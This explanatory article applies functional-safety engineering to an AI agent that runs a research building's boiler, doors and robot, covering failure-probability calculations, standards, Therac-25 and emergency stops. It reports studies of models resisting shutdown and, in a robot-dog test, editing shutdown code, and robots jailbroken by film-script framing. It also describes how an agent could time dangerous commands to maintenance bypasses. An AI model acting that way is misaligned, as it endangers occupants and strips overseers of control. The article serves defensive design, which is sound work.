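accidents per year = λ × d ÷ (d + 2/τ)

For the boiler, that is 0.0175 × d ÷ (d + 2). The table compares it with simple multiplication, leaving out the relief valve.

| Unsafe commands per year | Commands × average PFD | Accidents per year, from the fuller formula |
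|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0058 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.0150 |
| 365 | 3.2 | 0.0174 |
| 8,760 | 77 | 0.0175 |

At one command a year, simple multiplication gives the more pessimistic result because it counts every command that arrives during a single hidden fault, even though the first would have caused the accident and led to a repair. The figure of one accident in 114 years is therefore somewhat cautious.

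The interlock thus limits the accident rate, and engineers can calculate that limit without knowing the agent's goals or how often it will misbehave. Omron likewise states that in high-demand operation generally, the accident rate equals the rate of dangerous failures.

The ceiling may still be too high. The relief valve reduces 0.0175 accidents a year to about one burst in 5,700 years, which misses the target of one in 10,000 years. The same hardware also gets a different rating, because a failure rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour is only SIL 1 by the measure for frequent demands. An owner who connects an agent to the boiler should therefore redo the calculation for frequent demands. In this example, a switch and valve with a combined failure rate of about 1.1×10⁻⁶ per hour would meet the target.

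The agent could also raise the ceiling by wearing out the equipment. A failure rate applies only under particular operating conditions, which are part of Lundteigen's definition of reliability. A gas valve's manufacturer may have assumed the valve would slam shut a few times a year, and one that does so every hour may fail much sooner. Limiting how often the burner can restart would reduce this wear.

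Even a perfect switch leaves the agent with some leverage. If the agent requests 12 bar on a freezing morning, the switch puts out the burner and the building loses its heat. The agent could get the same result with a stop command, but tripping the switch looks like a fault and may need a technician to reset it. The safety function prevents the boiler from bursting, but it can't guarantee steam. The laboratories also need their own safety functions, such as one that keeps the fume-hood fans above a minimum speed, because the boiler's switch doesn't protect chemists from toxic vapour.

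### How an agent could choose its moment

The ceiling holds only if the switch is in service whenever the agent sends an unsafe command. Technicians sometimes have to bypass a switch, or temporarily disable it, to test or repair it without interrupting the steam. Suppose they bypass the boiler's switch for 24 hours a year.

That is 24 hours out of 8,760, or 0.0027 of the year. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* adds planned downtime to the average PFD as a separate term. The total is 0.0088 + 0.0027, or about 0.0115, which is slightly above the limit for SIL 2. But the bypass makes little difference if demands arrive at random. With one demand a year, an accident would happen about every 87 years, compared with every 114 years without the bypass.

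The PFD changes greatly over the year, which the average doesn't show. Lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguish the average from the PFD at a given moment. The boiler's PFD is about 0.00005 on the day after a test and 0.0175 just before the next one. During a bypass it is 1, because the switch can't act.

Unlike a broken transmitter, the building's agent can wait for the bypass, because it reads the maintenance tickets. Waiting until just before the annual test would raise its chance of getting past the switch from 0.0088 to 0.0175. Waiting for the bypass would raise it to 1, leaving only the relief valve as protection. Shortening the bypass from 24 hours to one would lower the average PFD to 0.0089, but an agent that knew about that hour could do just as much harm, because the pressure can climb within minutes.

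An agent could exploit a systematic fault in a similar way. If the gas valve always sticks when gas is at full flow, an agent that worked this out from old repair reports could set the burner to full flow before raising the pressure. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) would then be a poor measure of the danger, because the agent would have chosen the conditions under which the valve fails.

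The simplest remedy is to shut off the gas by hand before starting the bypass and leave it off until the switch is back in service. If the building needs steam during the work, a technician can run the burner locally with the agent disconnected. Hiding the maintenance schedule from the agent would help less, since the agent might infer the date from a technician's booking or a missing signal. These precautions work only if the agent can't set a bypass itself.

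Engineers can consider such cases in the hazard analysis required by the draft third edition of IEC 61508. According to the scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, this analysis must cover malevolent and unauthorised actions, but the draft leaves most of the precautions against them to separate security standards. The yearly frequency of a deliberate act by an agent also seems hard to estimate. A more cautious analysis would assume that the agent sends the worst command during the bypass, then check what else prevents the accident.

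### Should safety functions contain AI?

A pressure switch is easy to trust because it does so little, but some hazards are harder to detect. A simple sensor can register that something has entered a robot's path but can't distinguish a person from a trolley. This is a reason to put AI inside the safety function itself.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems and door locks. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), issued this guidance in December 2025. Their reasons were that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions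 independently and that it can produce plausible but false information.

The guidance is voluntary and accepts some AI near equipment. The agencies note that some modern local controllers already run small, pre-trained models, including some that help keep equipment in a known safe state. They expect language models to be used mostly on the business side, with data exported from the plant. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and providing a way back to conventional automation or manual control. The research building's agent already departs from this advice by changing setpoints by itself.

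Better models could weaken the argument from reliability. If a system passes about 300 representative trials without a failure, there is 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 demands. Showing that it meets SIL 3 would take about 3,000 such trials. A developer could run that many on a language model in simulation, but the trials would have to resemble real emergencies, and an agent or hijacker can search for a rare input that makes the model fail.

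Text can also influence a language model's decisions, a weakness that a pressure switch lacks. A hijacker might plant an instruction in a maintenance note, or the agent might argue that a shutdown would endanger the chemists. The model might also sympathise with the agent, as some models appeared to do when they mislabelled other AIs' refusals in the tests by Lynch and colleagues. No argument can stop a spring from closing a valve, and for protection against coercion, that matters more than ordinary reliability.

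### What the standards allow

The standards bodies have been more open to AI. Their starting point is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The research building's boiler, with its agent and separate switch, is an example of a conventional safety function protecting people from AI-controlled equipment.

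*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a report that classifies AI by six usage levels and three technology classes. At level A1, the AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system. At level D, the AI has no part in the safety function, and engineers have separated the two well enough that the AI cannot affect the function. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety methods, class II only partly, and class III not at all.

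Flehmig and colleagues chose level D for their own system, which predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread in an enclosed space while a ship takes on fuel. Operators see the forecast and can act early. If the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn, a conventional controller shuts down the fuelling independently of the AI. A bad forecast could lead to unnecessary action, but it would not disable the shutdown. In tests on an open dataset from a laboratory channel, the average error in predicted concentration was 0.018, a little under twice the sensors' margin of error of ±0.01. A forecast with that error may be useful as a warning.

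Sitting outside the switch would not be enough to qualify the building's agent for level D. If the agent could bypass the switch or change the switch's limit, the engineers would not have separated the two. Unlike the hydrogen system, which only informs people, the agent commands the equipment.

TR 5469 suggests three arrangements for AI inside the safety function, and designers can combine them. A simpler backup can take over when it detects unsafe conditions, a supervisor can restrict the AI to a safe set of actions, or several AI components can vote. A backup or a supervisor keeps some of the protection outside the AI. Voting works poorly if all the components make the same mistake.

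TR 5469 only offers guidance, but ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, that sets requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the same three uses of AI in its scope. The comment period for the third part of TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the draft of IEC 61508 applies to class I software, and to class II software that also meets the requirements of TS 22440, but it makes no such provision for class III software. A large language model probably belongs in class III, since engineers can't review how its billions of learned parameters will respond to every emergency.

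The standards and the CISA guidance therefore disagree less than they appear to. The drafts could allow a small image-recognition model whose behaviour engineers can partly verify, but they contain no clear way to approve a general-purpose language model that decides whether to close the gas valve. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI inside safety functions only in rare cases, and point out that existing standards don't cover the additional work of training and monitoring it. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI where they need high integrity levels, for example to detect obstacles on the track. On the Copenhagen Metro, even train door management is SIL 3.

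### Using a language model to write the rules

A language model can also contribute before the equipment starts running. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use one to turn a machinery safety standard, ISO 13849, into a check that a computer can run. The model identifies the relevant quantities in the standard, and engineers are meant to verify the result. While the robot is working, the language model has no role. A fixed program allows the robot to keep moving only if:

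distance to the person ≥ top closing speed × response time + safety margin

Huang and colleagues suggest a margin of 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. Suppose the research building's robot needs 20 centimetres to brake and is travelling at 1 metre per second towards a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The slowest response the researchers measured was 58 milliseconds, in more than 10,000 runs across three scenarios. At a closing speed of 2.5 metres per second, the required distance is 2.5 × 0.058 + 0.30 metres, or about 44 centimetres.

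This distance is too short. The formula allows for the person's movement during the 58 milliseconds, but has no separate term for their movement while the robot brakes. Braking evenly from 1 metre per second over 20 centimetres takes 0.4 seconds, in which the person can walk another 60 centimetres. The two would collide while the robot was still moving. An engineer can find this error by hand because the rule is a single fixed formula. A similar error would be much harder to find in a language model that judged each situation afresh.

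The check also depends on a learned vision model that estimates where the person is. Huang and colleagues run it on two separate boards that monitor each other, which detected a frozen AI processor in about 2 milliseconds. They do not report how often the model misses a person, and a missed person would defeat the distance rule no matter how quickly the boards respond. They describe the design as a path towards the standard's requirements and do not claim full certification.

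Relying on engineers to verify the rules is also risky. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that people who start from an AI's hazard analysis tend to check the listed hazards and think less about missing ones. Siddique estimates that they spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking. The concern is reasonable, though the exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a theoretical model. In an earlier study Siddique cites, only 19 to 37% of the hazard scenarios from four language models were valid. Newer models may do better, but a longer list of valid hazards could make reviewers even less likely to look for others.

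Siddique's remedy is for people to analyse the hazards before they see the AI's answer, and then ask the AI what they missed. In the research building, the engineers might list overpressure and low water, and the model might add that a bypass coincides with the busiest morning for the sterilizers. The building's own agent is a poor choice for this job, because if it left out a hazard and nobody noticed, the engineers would not design a safety function for that hazard.

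## What makes an interlock independent

The boiler calculation assumed that the pressure switch and gas valve were separate from everything the agent commands. In practice, safety functions often share parts with the equipment they guard, because a second sensor or valve costs money and needs maintenance. Sharing parts is dangerous when a single fault, mistake or command can both raise the pressure and stop the interlock from acting.

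The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) sorts process plants into four designs by how much the ordinary control system shares with the safety instrumented system. In an air-gapped plant, the two have separate controllers, networks and programming workstations, often from different suppliers. An interfaced plant adds a simple data link between the two controllers. An integrated plant puts both controllers on one network and may use one workstation to program them. In a common design, the same controller does both jobs. By 2017 integrated plants were increasingly widespread, while common designs were still rare.

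### What an interlock can share

Suppose the building's owner saves the cost of the pressure switch by connecting the interlock to the boiler controller's own transmitter. The transmitter then sticks at 6 bar while the setpoint is 7. The controller keeps calculating an error of 1 bar, so the sum in its formula grows and the burner fires harder. The real pressure passes 10 bar, but the interlock still gets a reading of 6 and leaves the gas on. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, describes the same problem in an industrial heater with a single flow transmitter. IEC 61511 discourages shared parts in general and rules them out when, as here, one failure both starts the hazard and blocks the protection.

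Boiler guidance differs on whether a low-water fuel cutoff can share a sensor with the water-level control. The UK's Combustion Engineering Association (2024) wants the two cutoffs to be mechanically and electrically independent of each other, but allows the probe that controls the water level to serve as one of them. The insurer AXA XL wants the last cutoff to have no purpose beyond shutdown and an alarm. If a boiler has two cutoffs, each should have its own connecting pipe, so that one blockage can't disable both. AXA XL's rule suits the research building better, because an agent that could recalibrate a shared probe could also change the water level at which the fuel cuts off.

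When one controller runs the logic for both the burner and the interlock, a crash or a programming mistake can affect both. Jenkins and Goble (2016), in *Integrated Safety for a Single BMS*, a white paper on boiler burners, add that many sites let engineers change a control program with little formal approval, whereas a change to a safety program needs justification and sign-off. The stricter rule is easier to enforce when the safety program has its own controller.

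The final device is the part that acts, such as the gas valve. Two switches that close the same valve offer no protection if that valve jams.

Several valves can also depend on one power supply. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes an oil and gas installation where some emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. The slow valves all drew hydraulic pressure from one unit, which technicians had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. A valve with a closing spring avoids this because it needs no power to close. The fume hoods are safe only while their fans run, so they need a backup power supply that the agent can't switch off.

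An interlock that gets its readings or limits over the building's network depends on that network working. Anyone who can send messages on the network may be able to change the limits. In the Triton attack on a petrochemical plant, intruders got into the safety controllers through the plant's network.

Maintenance staff can repeat the same mistake on several devices. Hauge and colleagues found three pressure transmitters on which someone had set the measuring range the wrong way round. Assigning different technicians to different devices helps, but not if they all follow work orders the agent wrote.

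Of the things two devices can share, design assumptions are the hardest to notice, because devices of different makes can be based on the same wrong assumption. On one installation, four shutdown valves couldn't close without help from pipeline pressure. Elsewhere, engineers had installed 11 valves that open on failure where the plant needed valves that close on failure.

The table gives one way to separate each item in the research building.

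| Shared item | Boiler | Doors | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pressure switch on its own pipe | Smoke detectors wired to the fire alarm panel | Safety laser scanner, apart from the AI's cameras |
| Logic | Relay that cuts the current to the gas valve | Relay in the fire alarm panel | Safety controller, apart from the computer that plans movements |
| Final device | Shut-off valve, apart from the valve that regulates the flame | Inside handle that pulls back the bolt | Relays that cut motor power, and brakes on the arm |
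| Power | Spring closes the valve when the current stops | Handle works without electricity | Springs apply the brakes when the power fails |
| Network | Technician sets the limit with a tool at the switch | No network command can block the fire release | Limits change only through a cable at the robot |
| Maintenance staff | Different technicians for switch and controller | Fire alarm contractor tests the release | Someone other than the robot's programmer tests the limits |
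| Design assumptions | Test the valve at full gas flow | Test with someone inside who has no badge | Test with the heaviest load at top speed |

The inside handle is the most independent device in the table, because it uses no sensor, program or electricity. It only helps people get out, so an engineer who needs to get into a locked boiler room should have a mechanical key.

### Why a second switch helps less than expected

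An owner who doubts the boiler's switch and valve can install a second pair. Engineers call each complete set, from sensor to valve, a channel. Either channel can shut off the gas by itself, so an accident can happen only if both fail.

With the boiler's failure rate λ and yearly test interval T, λT is about 0.0175 and one channel's average PFD is 0.0088. If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)². The average of this curve over the year is one third of its final value:

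independent part = (λT)² ÷ 3 ≈ 1.0×10⁻⁴

This would be more than 80 times better than a single channel, but it ignores common-cause failures. Engineers allow for those with a beta factor, β, which is the share of one channel's failures that also disable the other. A shared failure takes out both channels at once, so the single-channel formula applies to it. With a β of 5%:

shared part = β × λT ÷ 2 ≈ 4.4×10⁻⁴

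exida, a certification company, adds the two parts together, which gives about 5.4×10⁻⁴. (Its full formula also removes the shared failures from the independent part. Lundteigen and Rausand note that engineers often skip this small correction.) Shared failures account for about four fifths of the remaining risk, and the second channel makes the protection only 16 times better. In this simple model, a third channel would lower the total only to about 4.4×10⁻⁴, because the same shared failures would disable it too.

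Even 5% may be too optimistic. Hauge and colleagues, led by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. Of 279 hidden dangerous failures in shutdown valves, 68 occurred in events that affected several valves. The team recommended a β of 12% for these valves, compared with 5% in the industry's data handbook, and between 11% and 20% for other safety equipment. The updated values in the handbook's next edition, Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke's *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (2021), are based on this study.

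With a β of 12%, the boiler's two channels have an average PFD of about 0.0012, which lowers them from SIL 3 to SIL 2. The right β for a particular boiler is uncertain, since estimates for shutdown valves ranged from 5% to 40% between installations, and conditions at sea differ from those in a boiler room. But the engineers would probably gain more by giving the two channels separate pipes and different technicians than by buying a third channel.

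### The agent as a shared cause

A beta factor summarises past faults, such as blocked pipes and bad calibrations. None of the 12,000 records involved an agent that could change the settings of both channels. If the building's agent can do that, it can raise both pressure limits to 20 bar in the same minute, and the protection is then certain to fail.

Even a small chance of this would outweigh the risk from equipment failures. With one ordinary demand a year, the two channels allow about 0.00054 accidents a year, leaving out the relief valve. Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance each year that the agent disables both channels and raises the pressure. This adds 0.001 accidents a year, almost twice as many as equipment failures cause. Adding more channels would not reduce this added risk if the agent could write to all of them.

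Raising β to cover the agent wouldn't work either, because β multiplies the rate at which equipment fails. If the owner bought valves that seized half as often, the calculated risk from the agent would also halve, even though the agent hadn't changed. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to software failures in digital control systems. This is useful when two controllers might contain the same programming error, but an agent that deliberately changes two sound controllers needs different treatment.

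Engineers can instead trace every route from the agent to each channel and remove the ones that let it change anything. The obvious routes are the agent's own account and the network, but it may also be able to use a shared workstation or send a technician a work order to raise the limit. At least one channel should have no such route. A switch with a mechanical setting comes close to meeting that requirement.

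### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced much of the danger to the manufacturer's decision to give software more responsibility for safety and not to duplicate all of the hardware protection in the machine's predecessor, the Therac-20. The manufacturer was Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, and it could run without its computer, which only added convenience.

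One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from code for the Therac-6, a still older machine. Several tasks in the program shared data without proper coordination, so the outcome could depend on exactly when an operator pressed a key. Thousands of hours of use in factories and hospitals had not revealed the problem.

AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a small switch, modified it and claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the modification in September, and Leveson and Turner report that its machine overdosed a patient in December.

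The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. In February 1987 it asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable, which puts the right equipment into the beam. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too high. Like the boiler's switch, this circuit responds directly to the danger, and it works whether the cause is a broken part or any of many software errors.

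The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that had caused two of the overdoses, but nobody had recognised it because hardware interlocks had prevented injuries. The machine's safe record was therefore little evidence that its software was safe, and Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs. The same reasoning applies to reusing an agent. If the building's agent requested dangerous pressures several times and the switch put out the burner each time, the owner would see two years without an accident and might install the agent in a second building that has no such switch.

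Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson's retrospective *The Therac-25* (2017) found that designers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the remaining hardware backups. Leveson also distrusts failure probabilities because they leave out whatever is hard to quantify. The US Navy's submarine safety programme accepts only evidence that people can verify, and by 2017 no submarine under its rules had been lost in 54 years. That record has many possible causes. The boiler's PFD is still useful for deciding how often to test a valve, but a PFD that leaves out the agent repeats the mistake in AECL's analysis.

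### Hard-wired and programmable interlocks

The boiler's interlock is hard-wired, so its behaviour depends on how a technician has connected physical parts. A programmable interlock runs on a safety controller, a computer that manufacturers design and certify for this purpose.

Programmable interlocks are more flexible than hard-wired ones. A fume hood might need one air flow when open, another when closed, and a third for ten minutes after someone spills a solvent. An engineer can program this in an afternoon, whereas hard-wiring it takes a relay or timer for every condition. Safety controllers can also test themselves continuously and report many faults within seconds, so fewer failures stay hidden until the annual test.

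A hard-wired interlock is easier to test completely than a program. If it has four on/off inputs and no timers or memory, there are 16 combinations, and a technician can try them all in a morning. A program whose behaviour depends on the order and timing of events has too many cases to test them all, as the Therac-25 showed. Every change to the program also requires new tests.

Hard-wired and programmable interlocks differ most in how exposed they are to an agent. Someone has to stand next to a hard-wired switch to change it, but a programmable interlock may accept changes from a distant workstation, so an agent might be able to change it too. However, a person at a hard-wired switch could bypass it with a piece of wire and leave no record, whereas a safety controller might log the bypass.

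Jenkins and Goble nevertheless argue for using one certified controller for both control and safety on single-burner boilers, because two systems with different programming languages can confuse maintenance staff and lead to mistakes. The 2015 edition of NFPA 85, a US boiler code, allows the combination if the controller is certified to SIL 3 and its safety data are protected from being "unintentionally affected" by other programs. This rule addresses programming errors but doesn't cover an agent that changes a limit on purpose.

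They also dispute that separation always improves security, since two vulnerable controllers may be no better than one that resists attack. That is a fair point about outsiders who have to break in, but the building's agent already has an account, so what matters is whether that account can change the safety program. Many boiler rules require external devices or direct wiring to the fuel valves however good the controller is, according to AIChE's *Top Ten Failure Modes Your Burner Management System Must be Protected Against* (2018). The research building could likewise program the detailed rules for its fume hoods and hard-wire a minimum fan speed as a backup.

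### Safety controllers in robots

A robot needs programmable protection because its safe speed depends on where its arm is and who is nearby. A safety controller, separate from the one that drives the motors, measures each joint's speed, usually with two sensors. It cuts the motor power if the speed exceeds a limit or the sensors disagree. If the agent asks the research building's robot to swing its arm at 2 metres per second and the limit is 0.25 metres per second, the safety controller stops the robot.

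ISO 13849 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, with e the most reliable. Level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The standard also categorizes circuits by how they behave when a fault occurs. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which usually requires two channels.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, previously required at least level d with category 3. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* reports that the 2025 edition also accepts SIL 2 with either fewer than 4.43×10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour (about one in 258 years of continuous operation) or hardware that tolerates one fault. These grades describe how rarely the equipment fails, not whether the agent can change the speed limit.

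The new edition addresses that question separately, with cybersecurity requirements. It also requires far more protective functions. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20, compared with a few in 2011, and reports that every robot manufacturer has gaps to fill. However, ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots, household robots and service robots in places open to the public from the standard's scope. The research building's robot might therefore not be covered if visitors use the same corridors.

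### When the same movement can help or harm

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers used only text to make AI-controlled robots accept dangerous tasks. The robots refused direct commands such as hitting a person, but complied when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put an explosive device. Newer models resist such tricks much more often, but people's safety shouldn't depend on the latest model refusing every time. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, therefore proposes that robots in homes and hospitals have safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arm can't enter and a physical emergency brake.

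Barez also gives an example that is a hard test for this proposal. A robot pouring boiling water makes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Barez uses this to show why an AI model's judgement is unreliable in the physical world. But a speed limiter has no judgement, and it measures the same joint angles, speeds and forces in both cases.

A protected zone around the child's hand would help if it kept out the water as well as the robot's arm. But it would also stop the robot from handing someone a cup or helping a patient eat. Barez expects robots to assist elderly people, which often means touching them, so a zone that no robot arm can enter suits a factory better than a hospital ward.

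Designers can sometimes make the movement safe in every context. A kettle that heats water only to a warm drinking temperature is much less likely to scald anyone, and a force limit lets a robot touch a patient without crushing them. In the research building, a sealed, unbreakable container would make it less dangerous for the robot to drop acid in a corridor. The inside handle opens the door whether the agent locked it for the night or to trap a student.

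In other cases, a simple sensor can detect the part of the context that matters. The robot could pour boiling water only at a fixed station, where a closed screen keeps hands out and a valve opens when a mug presses down a switch. A switch on each fume hood could keep the fan at full speed whenever the hood is open. Heating is harder, because the normal night temperature is harmful only to someone working late. A wall button that provides two hours of heat, whatever the agent commands, would let people signal that they are in the room.

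If neither approach works, the protection has to recognise the situation, and that usually requires an AI vision model. Suppose a robot pours 20 hot drinks a day, someone's hand is in the way 1% of the time, and the model misses one hand in 1,000. A hand is in the way about 73 times a year, so the robot scalds someone roughly once in 14 years. An agent that wanted to hurt someone could scald people much more often by waiting until steam covered the camera.

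Limits on a robot's force, speed and distance can't prevent every harm. A tablet that treats one patient can poison another, and the robot would hand it over with the same gentle movement in either case. Someone therefore has to check the choice of tablet before the robot delivers it.

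## Stopping the machine and taking over from the agent

Interlocks can't prevent every harm, so operators also need to be able to stop the equipment themselves and keep the building running afterwards. Machine designers have long had rules for stopping machines, and the research building's robot shows how those rules work.

### From the button to the motor

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a single human action trigger a machine's emergency stop. The stop must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, except protective functions such as releasing a trapped person.

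Suppose the robot's arm is swinging towards a chemist, who hits the red button on its side. The button has two contacts in separate circuits, and a small current flows through both while the robot is working. Pressing the button forces both contacts apart. A simple device called a safety relay, which monitors the two circuits, then cuts off two signals to the drive, the electronics that power the arm's motor.

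Without those signals, the drive goes into safe torque off. The motor turns only while the drive feeds it current in a rapidly changing pattern, and safe torque off shuts down the part of the drive that produces that pattern. The agent can still request 2 metres per second, but the motor can't generate any force. Kollmorgen's *STO (Safe Torque Off)*, the documentation for one such drive, requires installers to connect both inputs to a safety device of at least performance level d, category 3.

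The robot needs current in both circuits to run, so a broken wire stops it just as pressing the button does. If one contact sticks, the other still stops the arm, and the relay won't reset until someone fixes the fault.

### Three ways to stop

Braking with the motors can stop a machine sooner than cutting the power immediately. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. The table shows how each applies to the research building's robot travelling at 1 metre per second, assuming that friction alone slows the wheels by 0.2 metres per second every second and that the motors can brake the robot within 20 centimetres.

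| Category | Power to the motors | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Rolls for another 2.5 metres |
| 1 | Stays on for braking, then goes off | Stops within 20 centimetres, then loses power |
| 2 | Stays on | Stops within 20 centimetres and holds its position under power |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment, according to *Emergency stop considerations*, a guide to the standard by the motor manufacturer JVL. A category 2 stop is useful for short pauses, but it leaves the motors powered, so a faulty command could set the robot moving again. The European Union's machinery regulation therefore requires the machine to monitor and maintain this kind of stop.

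During a category 1 stop, the drive's software still controls the motors while they brake. The IRC5, an industrial robot controller, cuts the power after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop* in its manual. If the research building's robot didn't brake when commanded, it could travel another metre before losing power. The timer has to be somewhere the agent can't change it, because a one-minute delay would make the stop almost useless.

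### Why releasing the button must not restart the machine

An emergency stop button stays pressed until someone twists it or pulls it out. Even then the machine should remain still until a person gives a separate start command, as Control Design explains. ABB's documentation quotes the same rule from IEC 60204-1.

Releasing the stop button should not restart the robot. Restarting should require a separate start command. Suppose a technician presses the stop button and reaches into the robot's arm to free a jammed sample tray, while the agent's last instruction, to go to the third floor, is still waiting. If a colleague released the button and that restarted the robot, the arm would move with the technician's hand inside. The start command should come from a physical button on the robot and not from a tool call, because an agent trying to keep working could send a start command every second,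 so that one arrived as soon as somebody released the stop button.

Safe torque off doesn't guarantee a safe reset by itself. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* warns that some drives may restart as soon as the two signals return, depending on their settings. An agent that could change those settings could make a safe reset dangerous.

Technicians making repairs need more protection than an emergency stop, which ISO 13850 does not count as protection against an unexpected start. Safe torque off leaves mains voltage inside the drive, so Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* calls for a separate switch to disconnect the mains. IEC 60204-1 also has clauses on disconnecting the supply and preventing unexpected starts.

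The usual procedure is called lockout. The technician turns off the main switch, puts a padlock on it and keeps the only key. They then release any stored energy, such as steam pressure or a raised load, and press start to check that nothing happens. If several people are working on the machine, each adds a padlock, and the power stays off until the last one has finished. A "maintenance mode" in the building management system is no substitute, because any account with enough permissions could end it.

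### When the stop is a message

The building management system also has an on-screen stop button for the robot. Clicking it sends a message over the network to the supervisory software, which checks the operator's account and passes the message to the robot's computer, where a program is supposed to stop the robot. A crashed server, a changed password or one edited line of code could prevent the stop.

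Even a physical stop button may only send a command to software. IMPO's *Motor Drive Safe Torque Off Improves Equipment Safety* describes emergency stops that signal a drive to slow the motor, which works only if the drive's software is running and intact. Safe torque off is built into the drive's hardware for this reason.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes what can happen when an agent has access to the software. A language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room, seeing through its camera and sending it movement commands. Pressing a button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" would shut the robot down at the model's next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by modifying the code responsible for it. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100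 simulated ones. Instructing the model to allow the shutdown reduced interference but did not eliminate it in simulation.

With only ten physical trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the vulnerability clearly arose because the stop ran through software the agent could alter.

### Why models interfere with a shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments without a robot, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The models worked through a list of maths problems, running a small program to get each one. Partway through, they learned that requesting the next problem would shut down their machine. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and carried on.

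OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. Telling them to allow it in the user's message reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the message gave the instruction to allow shutdown priority over all others. Under the least favourable conditions, some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

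Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. An engineer would naturally use the system prompt for a rule that the building's agent must accept being switched off.

A Google DeepMind team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The team's paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of runs with no advance instruction about shutdown and in 84% when the prompt told it to allow a shutdown. When the prompt also put the shutdown above every other instruction and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time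 when told that it would be wiped and replaced. The same prompts worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

All three models also accepted being shut down after they had finished their task. The team concluded that the models were trying to complete their work and that the experiment provides little evidence of a survival drive. A participant in a course project published by BlueDot repeated part of the test on o4-mini and got a similar result. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original prompts and in none with the clearer ones.

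One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that this explanation describes exactly what people worry about. A model that avoids shutdown so it can finish a maths problem could do the same for almost any goal, and clearer instructions would fix only one case at a time. Another commenter replied that following instructions is enough to explain the results, without assuming a general drive as well.

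The dispute over why agents resist being stopped matters for training models, but less for designing a way to stop the machine. Suppose the building's agent keeps the boiler running against the engineer's orders to finish a sterilizer cycle. The engineer has lost control of the boiler even if the agent isn't trying to preserve itself. Testing also can't rule out such failures. A thousand successful runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and nobody can test every wording an operator might use in an emergency.

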